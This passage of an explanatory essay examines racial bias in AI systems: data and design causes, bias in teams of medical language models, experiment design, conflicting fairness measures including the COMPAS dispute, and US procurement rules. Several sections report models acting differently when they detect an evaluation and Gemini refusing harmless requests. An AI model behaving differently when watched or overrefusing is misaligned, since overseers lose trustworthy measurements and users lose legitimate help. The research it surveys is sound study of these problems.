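A system also makes more mistakes on people who rarely appear in its training data. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a finding that a program trained on ImageNet was significantly worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom in pictures from countries such as Pakistan and India.

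The usual training objective makes this worse, because it adds up errors over everyone and a small group contributes little to the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of the examples come from White patients and 5% from Black patients. One version of a program is correct for 96% of White patients and 60% of Black patients. Another is correct for 94% of White patients and 90% of Black patients. The first is 94.2% accurate overall and the second 93.8%, so a developer who looks only at overall accuracy will choose the first, although it makes four times as many mistakes on Black patients.

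Test data can also hide bias when it underrepresents some groups. According to Suresh and Guttag, dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face datasets used for testing. Commercial programs could therefore do badly on this group and still get good overall scores, as *Gender Shades* showed.

Even a balanced data set may produce biased results if the same information means different things in different groups. Suresh and Guttag describe a project that analysed Twitter posts by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. General language tools misread some posts because certain emojis and hashtags had local meanings and some apparently aggressive phrases were lyrics by a local rapper. The researchers needed people from the community to interpret the posts. More posts would not have helped if the people labelling them had also misunderstood them.

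### Use in a setting the system was not built for

A system can also become harmful after its developers have finished with it. A model trained on data from Boston may fit the population of Indianapolis badly. Courts have used programs to help decide the length of sentences, although the programs were designed to estimate the risk of a future crime. Suresh and Guttag also cite a study of risk assessment in Kentucky, which found that evaluating the tool in isolation had led to unrealistic expectations of its benefits. A judge reads the score and decides how to act on it, so tests of the program alone can't predict what will happen to defendants. The developer's code of ethics has little influence on how the court uses the program, because the court is a different organisation.

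Most of these examples show that a mechanism can produce bias, but few show how much of a given system's bias comes from it. They also don't prove that guidelines are useless. In the insurance example, a guideline to check whether the label measures the same thing for every race would have led the engineers to the fault, if they had followed it. The argument from these mechanisms is strongest against rules that mention only race, good intentions or equal treatment.

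### Is the data or the design to blame?

Researchers who agree that bias has technical causes still disagree about which ones matter. In 2020 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased. He was commenting on a program that turned blurred photographs into sharp faces, most of them White. Suresh and Guttag, who mention the heated debate that followed, object that the statement treats data as fixed and ignores the human decisions that produced it, though they don't say the statement is false. They add that "not all problems should be blamed on the data".

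Hooker (2021), then a researcher at Google Brain, argues in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* that the way developers build a model also contributes to the harm. She starts with the practical limits of repairing data. Developers can collect more examples of a group or give its existing examples more weight, but only if they know which characteristics are causing the bias and have reliable labels for them and all their proxies. That is rarely possible with millions of images or web pages. People may also consider questions about their race intrusive, and data sets define racial categories differently.

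Developers also make choices that affect groups unequally even when the data stay the same. Hooker compares a model to a house built from a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms. One such choice is to use differential privacy, techniques that stop a model from revealing details about individuals in its training data. These techniques limit how much any single example can influence the model and add random noise. Hooker cites an experiment in which differential privacy reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. If a group has few examples, the model needs to learn a lot from each one, and the privacy techniques prevent this.

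Compressing a model, for example by removing some of its weights to make it smaller and cheaper to run, can have a similar effect. In experiments by Hooker and colleagues, compressed models lost accuracy disproportionately on rare groups, while their performance on common cases stayed much the same. Those experiments looked at gender and age, so applying the results to race is an inference. The length of training can also matter, because models tend to learn unusual examples late, and a developer may stop training before that happens.

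These examples show that a model doesn't simply reflect its data, but the data still matter. In each example, the design choice does the most harm to people who are rare in the data set. With plenty of examples of every group, compression and privacy techniques might do much less harm. Hooker accepts that the overall harm comes from data and design together, but argues that changing the design is often more feasible than collecting complete labels. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* makes a similar argument. It notes that a perfectly balanced data set is often impossible to get because the data reflect existing inequalities, and it suggests adding a measure of fairness to the training objective.

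Hooker also warns that blaming the data lets developers treat bias as somebody else's problem. Interviews reported in *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* offer some support. Some developers and entrepreneurs agreed that bias was a problem but felt no obligation to correct it because they had not intended it. One developer admitted to using biased data sets, explaining, "we're using the data we can get".

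Other critics think both camps define the problem too narrowly. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* cites arguments that methods for removing bias from data and algorithms address only some kinds of bias and can distract from more important harms. *Bias in the Machine?* holds that statistical corrections alone cannot achieve fairness. In the insurance example, changing the label would give Black patients their share of places in the programme, but they would still find it harder to get an appointment.

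### Bias in teams of medical models

Bias can also persist in systems built from several language models. Some developers have models discuss a case before deciding, hoping they will correct one another's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested these teams of models on 120 cases drawn from real emergency department records. Each team had five copies of the same model. The copies first judged the patient separately, then revised their answers twice after seeing some of the others' decisions. A final call to the model, in the role of the attending physician, combined the results into one decision.

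The researchers applied a paired test to the whole team. They changed only the patient's stated race, so that "a 47-year-old Black male" became "a 47-year-old White male", and compared the resulting triage levels, which run from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). They tested five models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and four communication patterns. In one pattern, every copy saw all the others' decisions. In the other three, the copies formed a ring, a chain or a hub with spokes.

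The Black version of the patient received more urgent triage on average than the White version in all 20 combinations of model and pattern, the opposite direction from the insurance example. The average gap was small, between about 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level, but the Black version received more urgent triage in 57 of the 60 runs (three per combination), and the other 3 showed no gap. The Hispanic and Asian versions also received more urgent triage than the White version in nearly every combination. The gap still counts as racial bias because the patients were otherwise identical. Wang, Wang and Yang add that emergency departments have limited capacity, so unnecessary urgency for one group uses up care that other patients may need.

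Written instructions did not remove the gap. The researchers told the final step to base its decision strictly on the clinical facts and not to let race influence it, which changed the gap by at most about 0.02 of a level and sometimes widened it. Removing race from the final step's input had equally little effect, because the five copies had already seen the patient's race and their triage levels reflected it. In a further experiment, where the copies had to explain their decisions, the team's triage level differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. The researchers call this "disparity laundering", because each decision looks reasonable on its own and the bias appears only when someone compares two versions of the same patient.

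They also gave every copy and the final step a longer instruction, which warned that language models can rely on stereotypes and asked for the same decision for an otherwise identical patient of any group. The gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations. Phi-4's average gap more than doubled, from 0.033 to 0.078 of a level. The researchers argue that correcting individual copies cannot fix a disparity that comes from how the team combines them. This doesn't fit their results very well, because the copies' separate answers already showed the gap before any discussion. Between those answers and the final decision, the gap grew in 12 combinations, shrank in 7 and stayed the same in 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a team preserves the bias of its models, but weaker evidence that the team's design makes it worse.

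Changing what the models saw worked better. In one design, each of the five copies received a different version of the patient: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no race stated. When every copy could see all the others' decisions, the final gap between the copies given the Black and White versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the ordinary team's. In the chain, where each copy saw only the previous copy's decision, the gap remained in two models and widened in three.

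A simpler change was to give every copy the version with no race stated. This removed the gap completely, since the Black and White versions became the same text, and accuracy stayed about the same. Deleting race worked here because only one word indicated it. In real medical records, other details can reveal a patient's race, as last year's spending partly did for the insurer.

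## What evidence would tell the two views apart

In the teams of medical models, deleting the patient's race removed the gap, but telling the models to ignore race did not. This is evidence against one kind of rule in one kind of system. It does not show that only new data can remove a bias that came from old data, because the source of a bias does not determine what can fix it.

### A biased label and a rule that overcomes it

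*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), by Blum and Stangl, proves mathematically that, under certain conditions, a program trained on biased records still learns the best possible classifier for the true data if its training must satisfy a fairness rule called equal opportunity. The records might, for example, give many qualified members of one group the wrong label. The rule requires the program to accept the same share of each group among the people labeled "hired".

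In an invented example, a program can see each applicant's race and whether the applicant is qualified. The records contain 800 qualified White applicants, all hired, and 100 qualified Black applicants, of whom recruiters hired 40 and rejected 60. A program that only minimises errors will reject all 100 Black applicants, because that contradicts 40 labels, while accepting them contradicts 60. Equal opportunity forbids this because the program would accept every White applicant labelled "hired" and no Black applicant with the same label. The program could instead reject everybody, which contradicts 840 labels, or accept every qualified applicant, which contradicts 60. It therefore accepts them all, which is the correct decision, even though nobody has corrected the labels.

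With only 10 qualified White applicants, the same rule would lead the program to reject everybody, because that would contradict 50 labels and accepting everybody would contradict 60. Blum and Stangl therefore require the favoured group to be large and the labels not to be too noisy. Some other fairness rules, including equal selection rates, don't recover the best classifier under such broad conditions. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends part of the analysis to programs that satisfy a fairness rule only approximately.

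Both sides could cite this result, because the remedy is a rule that works by changing the training objective, which is part of the design. The same is true of a guideline that makes an insurer's engineers replace a bad label. The two sides disagree about how much a guideline's text contributes, and whether it can do anything when nobody changes the data or the design.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a well-intentioned rule works. An instruction not to discriminate shows only what a company wanted. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several prompting methods for reducing bias and found that none consistently stopped bias transfer across models.

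### Three routes from a guideline to a decision

A guideline can influence a decision through the people who choose the data and labels, through post-training, or through the prompt.

If guidelines work through people, someone has to change a part of the system that affects its output, and an investigator can look for traces of that change. If a company adopts a code of ethics but leaves its hiring program's weights, inputs and threshold the same, the program will make the same decisions as before. Any improvement must then come from the people who use its scores.

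In post-training, a principle typically serves as an instruction for choosing between two answers. It can have an effect only if the model produces answers that differ on that principle, the judge prefers the less biased one, and the resulting change in the weights carries over to other tasks, such as screening résumés. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used the same harmful prompts to train models on two constitutions, and suggested that prompts tailored to the principles might have been better.

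Racial gaps in decisions are especially hard to train away like this, because they show up only when many answers are compared. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

For guidelines in a prompt to work, they have to change the model's decision and not only its explanation. Their wording affects what the model has to do. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares an instruction not to discriminate, an instruction to ignore race and gender, and a question about what the model would have decided without knowing either. To answer the question correctly, a model must predict its own behaviour in a situation it isn't in, and a model that is good at obeying prohibitions could still be bad at this.

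### What each view predicts

| What changes | If written principles can constrain bias | If bias comes from data and design |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the rules, while the data and design stay fixed | Bias falls, especially where the text is specific and someone applies it | Bias stays about the same |
| The data or label, while the rules stay fixed | Bias may fall, but no new principle limits what remains | Bias falls if the change repairs the cause |
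| Both | Bias falls further than with new data alone | Bias falls about as far as with new data alone |
| The case is realistic and only hints at race | The rule still works, because a principle covers cases its writers did not foresee | The rule loses most of its effect, because proxies still carry information about race |

Companies often change the rules and the data together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Suppose White applicants' callback rate is 10 percentage points higher than Black applicants'. New rules alone would reduce the gap to 9 points, new data alone to 4, and both together to 3. The rules reduce the gap by 1 point and the data by 6, but a company that changes both will see only the fall from 10 to 3 and may credit its new code of ethics. If both together closed the gap completely, the rules would reduce it by 1 point with the old data and 4 with the new,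 so each view would be partly right.

A code of ethics is supposed to make people change the data, so an experiment that holds the data fixed can't test whether the code works that way. To test this, researchers could give the code to randomly chosen development teams and leave every team free to change its system. If the teams with the code built less biased systems on average, the code worked, even if it worked entirely through better data. If systems became less biased even though their teams had changed nothing in them, that would be evidence against the view that bias comes from data and design.

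The last row of the table needs test cases with more detail than a name on a standard résumé. For example, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added company descriptions and signalled race through colleges.

### How to design a decisive experiment

Researchers can test a prompt by running the same applications with different prompt texts, but testing a constitution requires matched models. Huang and colleagues trained two models with the same data, settings, number of training steps and random seeds, so that only the constitution differed. They also tested Claude Instant 1.2, a released Anthropic model, but only as a rough reference because its product features could confound the comparison. A stronger design would train several models on each constitution to show how much models differ by chance.

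The experiment also needs a placebo text that is as long as the rule but doesn't mention race or fairness, such as an instruction to read every application carefully and check the dates. If the placebo reduces the gap as much as the rule does, the rule's meaning is not responsible. A comparison with an ordinary prompt can't show this, because the two prompts differ in length as well as meaning. In the *Self-Blinding* experiment, for example, the default prompt only asks for "yes" or "no", while the order not to discriminate adds a sentence.

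Researchers should choose their main measure before they see any results, as Vohra and Ravikiran did in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), their test of five models. They also corrected for the number of tests, because with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each of their 36 comparisons, about two would have looked significant even if race had no effect.

A finding of no bias is informative only if the experiment could have detected bias. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their medical triage results. They measured an added gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. Rewording the instructions seemed to change the racial contrast by 0.32 points, but they found that the Black names in that part of the test were on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank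 to 0.01.

A smaller gap in acceptance rates is not always an improvement. Suppose a model accepts 50% of White and 40% of Black applicants for interviews, but only 5% and 4% when given an anti-bias instruction. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 1, but the impact ratio (the Black rate divided by the White rate) is still 0.8, and hardly anyone gets an interview. Researchers should report the overall acceptance rate next to the gap and check that the model still distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones.

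A similar problem affects tests in which a model can decline to answer. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, asks questions with an "unknown" option. One of its scores is calculated from the share of stereotyped answers among all answers other than "unknown", multiplied by two, minus one. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means all of those answers were stereotyped.

A model's bias score can fall even if it still chooses the stereotype at the same rate on each type of question. Suppose a model answers 50 questions of one type, choosing the stereotype in 45, and 50 of another type, choosing it in 25. Its score is 0.40. After an intervention, it answers only 10 questions of the first type, choosing the stereotype in 9, and answers the second type as before. Its score falls to 0.13 because the first type now makes up a smaller share of its answers. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) corrects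 for this by reweighting the new answers to match the original mix of questions, which restores the score to 0.40 in this example.

### Principles mixed with examples, and familiar tests

Post-training usually mixes principles with examples and human preferences, and developers often change the base model at the same time. Gao and colleagues found that the racial gap in hiring decisions changed direction between older and newer models, and they suggest post-training as a likely reason. But they compared successive releases, so we can't tell from the result whether written principles, new examples or something else caused the change. Separating these possible causes would require at least four versions of the same model: one trained with principles, one with examples, one with both and one with neither.

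A model may also learn to answer a published test without becoming less biased elsewhere, if the questions or descriptions of them get into its training data. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite an experiment in which training models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed raised their scores on safety tests. The models did not mention being tested. Using new test cases and keeping them private until the experiment is over reduces this problem, but a model may still recognise the format.

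### Does noticing a test change the measured bias?

A paired test is easy to recognise when a model sees both candidates at once, because almost nothing differs except the names. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people who needed help with medical bills, rent or education. In the obvious version, the appeals were identical except for names that signalled race. The typical model split the money equally every time, and the average gap between White and other claimants was $36. In the disguised version, the claimants also had different stories, which Lukk balanced across races over the whole set of prompts. Equal splits almost disappeared, and the average gap rose to $121.

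Lukk suggests that the models may have detected the test, or may have learned how to respond to prompts that look like bias tests. They may also have split the money equally because that is the right response to identical needs. The averages ignore the direction of each model's gap, so random variation between different appeals would raise the disguised figure even if race had no influence.

Vohra and Ravikiran added a missing control by asking models to rank four applications that were identical except for either the race suggested by the names or an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. The models gave tied ranks every time in both versions, so the ties were not specific to race. When asked the purpose of the hobby version, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, the same rate as for the race version.

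When the applications were disguised, the models gave this explanation unprompted only 2% of the time, yet they still showed no significant racial difference. The hiring results were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the largest Lukk had found, but the lending and medical triage results were not. This is good evidence against a large hidden bias in how these five models respond to names, but it is little evidence about how they respond to dialect or other signals of race.

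Stronger evidence that models behave differently when they know about a test comes from research on topics other than race. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the answer would decide whether a donation went to a good or a bad cause. Many models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation made the shift much smaller in almost all the models tested. The shift nearly vanished in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the note changed, so it must have caused the difference. But a model may read the note as a request to behave well, which is not quite the same as working out for itself that it is in a test.

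The evidence on gender is harder to interpret. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found that prompts resembling a gender-bias test made six open models more likely to use "they" and less likely to use "he". However, some prompts asked for a "gendered pronoun" where others asked for a "word", which changes the question as well as making the test more obvious.

Researchers can't rule out test awareness just because a model never mentions it. Heidari and colleagues looked for signs of it in the internal activity of six open models. A simple measure of that activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance in every model, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it suspected a test. The measure was also a poor predictor of which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. This difference in activity already existed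 in the base versions of the two Olmo models they examined and became clearer after the first stage of post-training. The measure may partly reflect the style of test questions, so it doesn't prove that the models changed their behaviour because they recognised a test.

An anti-bias instruction can itself reveal that someone is testing for bias. A decisive experiment would therefore compare the instruction with a placebo instruction, both when the test is obvious and when it is disguised. If the anti-bias instruction reduced bias only in the obvious tests, a company could not expect the same benefit with real applicants.

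Telling the model that the applicants are real works less well than disguising the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that produces a particular marker more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but saying that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. A model can be in deployment and still be under evaluation, since developers also test models that are already in use.

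## Can a written principle say what fairness requires?

Any test of whether a rule reduces bias needs a measure of bias, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on another. A developer who wants to obey the rule "be fair" therefore has to decide what it requires. Clearer wording helps only partly, because researchers have proved that several reasonable measures of fairness usually conflict.

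### Three measures of fairness

Suppose a program estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default, and the lender uses the estimates to decide whom to refuse. Someone who asks the lender to treat racial groups fairly might mean any of these:

- Equal selection rates: the lender refuses the same share of each group, which gives an impact ratio of 1.0.
- Equal error rates: the lender makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. The false positive rate is the share of good borrowers it refuses, and the false negative rate is the share of defaulters it accepts.
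- Calibration: a score means the same thing in each group. Of the applicants with an estimated risk of 60%, 60% default, whatever their race.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give reasons for wanting both calibration and a form of equal error rates. The case for equal error rates is that good borrowers in one group have done nothing to deserve higher risk scores than good borrowers in another. The case for calibration is that if a score of 60% meant a real risk of 70% in one group and 50% in the other, a loan officer would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates reasonable for jobs or university places but hard to justify for predictions of crime.

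In an invented example, 4,000 people from each of two racial groups apply for a loan. In Group A, 1,600 of them (40%) would default, and in Group B, 1,200 (30%) would. These percentages are the groups' base rates. The program gives every applicant a risk score of either 60% or 20%, and both scores are accurate in both groups. The 60% score goes to 2,000 people in Group A and 1,000 in Group B. The table compares three policies. If the lender refuses only some of the people with a given score, it picks them at random.

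| Policy | Share refused (A / B) | Refused applicants who would have defaulted (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | False negative rate (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone with a 60% score | 50% / 25% | 60% / 60% | 33% / 14% | 25% / 50% |
| Refuse 1,500 people in each group | 37.5% / 37.5% | 60% / 47% | 25% / 29% | 44% / 42% |
| Refuse 1,500 people in Group A and 1,375 in Group B | 37.5% / 34% | 60% / 49% | 25% / 25% | 44% / 44% |

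If the lender refuses everyone with a 60% risk score, it treats people with the same score the same way, but a borrower in Group A who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in Group B. To equalise the error rates, the lender has to accept 500 people in Group A with a 60% risk while refusing 375 people in Group B with a 20% risk. Each policy is fair by one measure, and the lender can't tell from a rule against racial bias which one the rule requires.

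### Why the measures conflict

The program in this example has no hidden fault. The conflict comes from the different base rates, and Chouldechova gives a formula that shows how. Let *p* be the base rate, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. Then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

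When the lender refuses everyone with a 60% score, this gives an FPR of 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75 = 0.33 for Group A and 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.5 = 0.14 for Group B. If the groups have the same PPV but different values of *p*, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR, except in special cases such as a lender that never refuses a good borrower.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone decides which scores are too high. Their three conditions are calibration, the same average score for good borrowers in both groups, and the same average for defaulters in both groups. The invented program meets only the first. Good borrowers average 33% in Group A and 26% in Group B, while defaulters average 50% in Group A and 40% in Group B.

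No program could do better without predicting perfectly. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. If good borrowers have an average score of *x* and defaulters an average of *y*, then *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). Suppose *x* and *y* are the same in both groups and only *p* differs. A higher *p* makes the left side smaller and the right side larger, so the equation can hold for both groups only if both sides are zero. That requires *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every good borrower scores 0% and every defaulter scores 100%.

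The conditions are therefore compatible only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. With equal base rates, a program could meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, but this would be useless for choosing borrowers. The conflict is small when the base rates are close. If 39% of Group B would default instead of 30%, refusing everyone with a 60% score would produce false positive rates of 33% and 31%.

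The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement, so both supporters of guidelines and people who want to remove bias by changing the data or the design have to choose a measure of fairness. Better data can reduce the conflict between measures by making predictions more accurate, and it can correct base rates that were wrong because the label was wrong. But if the true base rates differ between groups and prediction remains imperfect, somebody still has to decide which inequality to accept.

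### The dispute over COMPAS

A public dispute about COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for American courts, centred on this choice. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), a study for the news organisation ProPublica, compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. The predictions were correct about equally often, for 59% of White and 63% of Black defendants, but the types of mistake differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants as higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of White defendants as lower-risk.

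Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that COMPAS scores were racially biased. It gives the position of Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, which argued that a high-risk rating meant about the same thing for both races because similar shares of the Black and White defendants who received one went on to reoffend. ProPublica replied that the results looked very different from the viewpoint of defendants whom COMPAS had wrongly classified as future criminals.

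Chouldechova found that both sides had described the data correctly. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, but 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were recorded as reoffending. With that difference, a program whose ratings meant the same for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in building the data set raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

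How much each measure matters in practice depends on how a court uses the scores. Chouldechova analyses a hypothetical policy that gives defendants rated high-risk the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. If those sentences were twelve months and zero, ProPublica's false positive rates would mean that, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants served about 2.6 months more on average than White defendants (12 months × the difference of 21.4 percentage points). A judge comparing two defendants with the same score has more reason to care about calibration.

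The base rates may be wrong, because arrests are an imperfect measure of reoffending. In the national figures Chouldechova cites, the police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Neither Northpointe nor ProPublica could solve that problem by choosing a different measure of fairness.

### Ignoring race or correcting for it

People also disagree about whether a ban on racial bias requires decision-makers to ignore race or to consider it and correct for disadvantage.

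Suppose a fire department promotes people by exam score. Its records show that Black firefighters do as well in the higher post as White firefighters who scored five points more, perhaps because fewer Black firefighters could afford a preparation course. One post is open, and the best candidates are a White firefighter with 80 points and a Black firefighter with 78. If the department ignores race, it promotes the White candidate. If it corrects for the exam's error by adding five points to the Black candidate's score, it promotes the Black candidate. Both decisions follow from a sincere attempt to reward ability without racial bias.

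US law leans towards ignoring race in such a case. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) says that employers cannot use different tests for different racial groups, even for good, non-discriminatory reasons. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) warn that courts may treat many techniques for making algorithms fairer as affirmative action. They add that recent decisions on university admissions reject numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. *Race-Aware Algorithms* questions an assumption behind this debate, that a developer who considers race to prevent bias against Black people has thereby discriminated against White people.

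But a program that ignores race can still discriminate by using proxies for race. Le, writing for the Greenlining Institute, a policy group, argues that developers need data on race to find and correct such discrimination.

A more specific guideline could reduce the disagreement by separating the use of race in testing from its use in decisions. The fire department could use race to check its exam, discover the five-point error and replace the exam with a better one for everybody. Nobody would receive extra points because of race. This is often the best solution where a better exam exists, but the department would still have to decide whom to promote in the meantime. It doesn't end the legal dispute either, since the Justice Department's 2026 opinion on disparate impact objects to pressure on employers to avoid unequal results.

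### Google's image generator

A goal can also be sensible in most cases and wrong in some that its authors didn't consider. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. The company's own account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), explains that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people. Gemini's users live all over the world, and somebody who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity.

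Google wanted accurate pictures when users asked for a specific group, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting. According to Raghavan, two things went wrong. The tuning didn't account for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people, so some pictures were historically inaccurate. Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

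The account describes tuning and doesn't quote any instructions, so it can't show whether a badly written rule caused the failure. Google might have had the right rule and trained the model badly. Still, a guideline could include Raghavan's distinction between general and specific requests. That distinction wouldn't settle whether a picture of "a group of chief executives" should reflect the racial mix of actual chief executives, the mix of the whole population or equal numbers of each race.

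Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of the responses had "shown bias", according to Michigan Public (2024). He promised structural changes, a better launch process and more testing as well as updated product guidelines. Google evidently did not think new guidelines alone would be enough.

### The US government's definition of "unbiased"

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025. It argues for its rules by citing a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. The order doesn't name the model, but the description fits the complaints about Gemini. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that comply with two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy first and acknowledge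 uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

The order's definition of DEI in AI includes racial discrimination, manipulating how often a model represents different races, and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The definition therefore classes discrimination and some common remedies for it as the same kind of fault. Suppose an image model shows almost no Black doctors because they are rare in its training pictures, and a developer tunes it to show more. Many AI ethics codes would treat this as reducing bias, but an official applying the order could treat it as introducing bias.

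*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's guidance to agencies on putting the order into practice, repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the order's most disputed words, "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must ask sellers for documents such as a summary of the model's training and known risks. They may also ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests, for example on pairs of political prompts. The guidance doesn't set a measure of bias or a level a model must reach.

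The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, then drafted a standard contract clause. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies and trade groups had objected that "unbiased AI principles" was too vague. One group, which represents contractors that supply other companies' models, said its members could not guarantee that a model was neutral.

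The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, mostly drops the phrase and a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that give accurate and objective answers. They must also report within seven days any changes that materially increase bias. The government can test a model for "bias" and "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time.

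Reactions were mixed. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supported testing models for bias but said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

The requirement remains in force elsewhere in the government. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a Pentagon memo of 20 October made compliance with the White House's directives mandatory and supplied contract templates. In a similar dispute outside AI, 19 states and Washington, D.C., are challenging a March 2026 order that bans "racially discriminatory" DEI activity by federal contractors, according to Law360's *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is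 Unclear, Illegal*.

The order has much more force than a voluntary code, since a seller that breaks its contract and doesn't correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay to remove the model. But people still disagree about what "unbiased" means, and the stronger penalties have made that disagreement more important, because a developer could lose a contract for a change that another customer requires.

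### Choosing a measure and publishing it

Supporters of guidelines can reply, as they can to the charge of vagueness, that a guideline can make developers choose a measure, justify it and publish the choice. This is a good answer to the mathematical problem, because a developer can still defend one measure even though the theorem rules out satisfying all of them at once. The lender in the example could publish the whole table and explain that it kept the same cut-off for everyone because equal error rates would mean lending to 500 people who would probably default. A regulator might disagree, but could see what the lender had decided and how the decision disadvantaged Group A. With COMPAS, the argument over which measure to use took place only after courts had begun to use the program.

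The requirement has to be fairly strict to work, because developers who can choose which figures to publish can pick the most flattering. One company could truthfully report that COMPAS's ratings meant the same for both races, and another could truthfully report that its errors fell more heavily on Black defendants. A useful guideline would therefore require developers to publish base rates, selection rates, both error rates and calibration for every racial group, whichever measure they prefer. Someone other than the seller should also check the figures. Hickok (2026) criticises the White House guidance for allowing sellers to evaluate themselves.

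Even complete and accurate figures can fail to reveal bias in the label, which is the outcome a system is trained to predict. The health insurer that offered places to half as many Black patients as equally sick White ones would meet all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, because it predicted its label, spending, perfectly. The guideline would therefore have to require the insurer to justify its choice of label as well as its choice of fairness measure.

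The reply works best for a tool that makes one kind of decision, with outcomes that someone can check later. A general-purpose language model might assess a loan, write a story and draw a picture. Its developer can't choose one fairness measure that suits all three, and a story or a picture has no correct outcome from which to calculate an error rate. For loans, the bank that uses the model can choose better, since it knows its applicants and can find out who repaid.

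## Do codes of ethics and audit laws change what organisations do?

A bank that could measure the fairness of its loans may never do so. Researchers have tested experimentally whether a code of ethics changes software developers' decisions. Audit laws add the threat of a fine, and New York City's has been in force long enough to study.

### An experiment with a professional code

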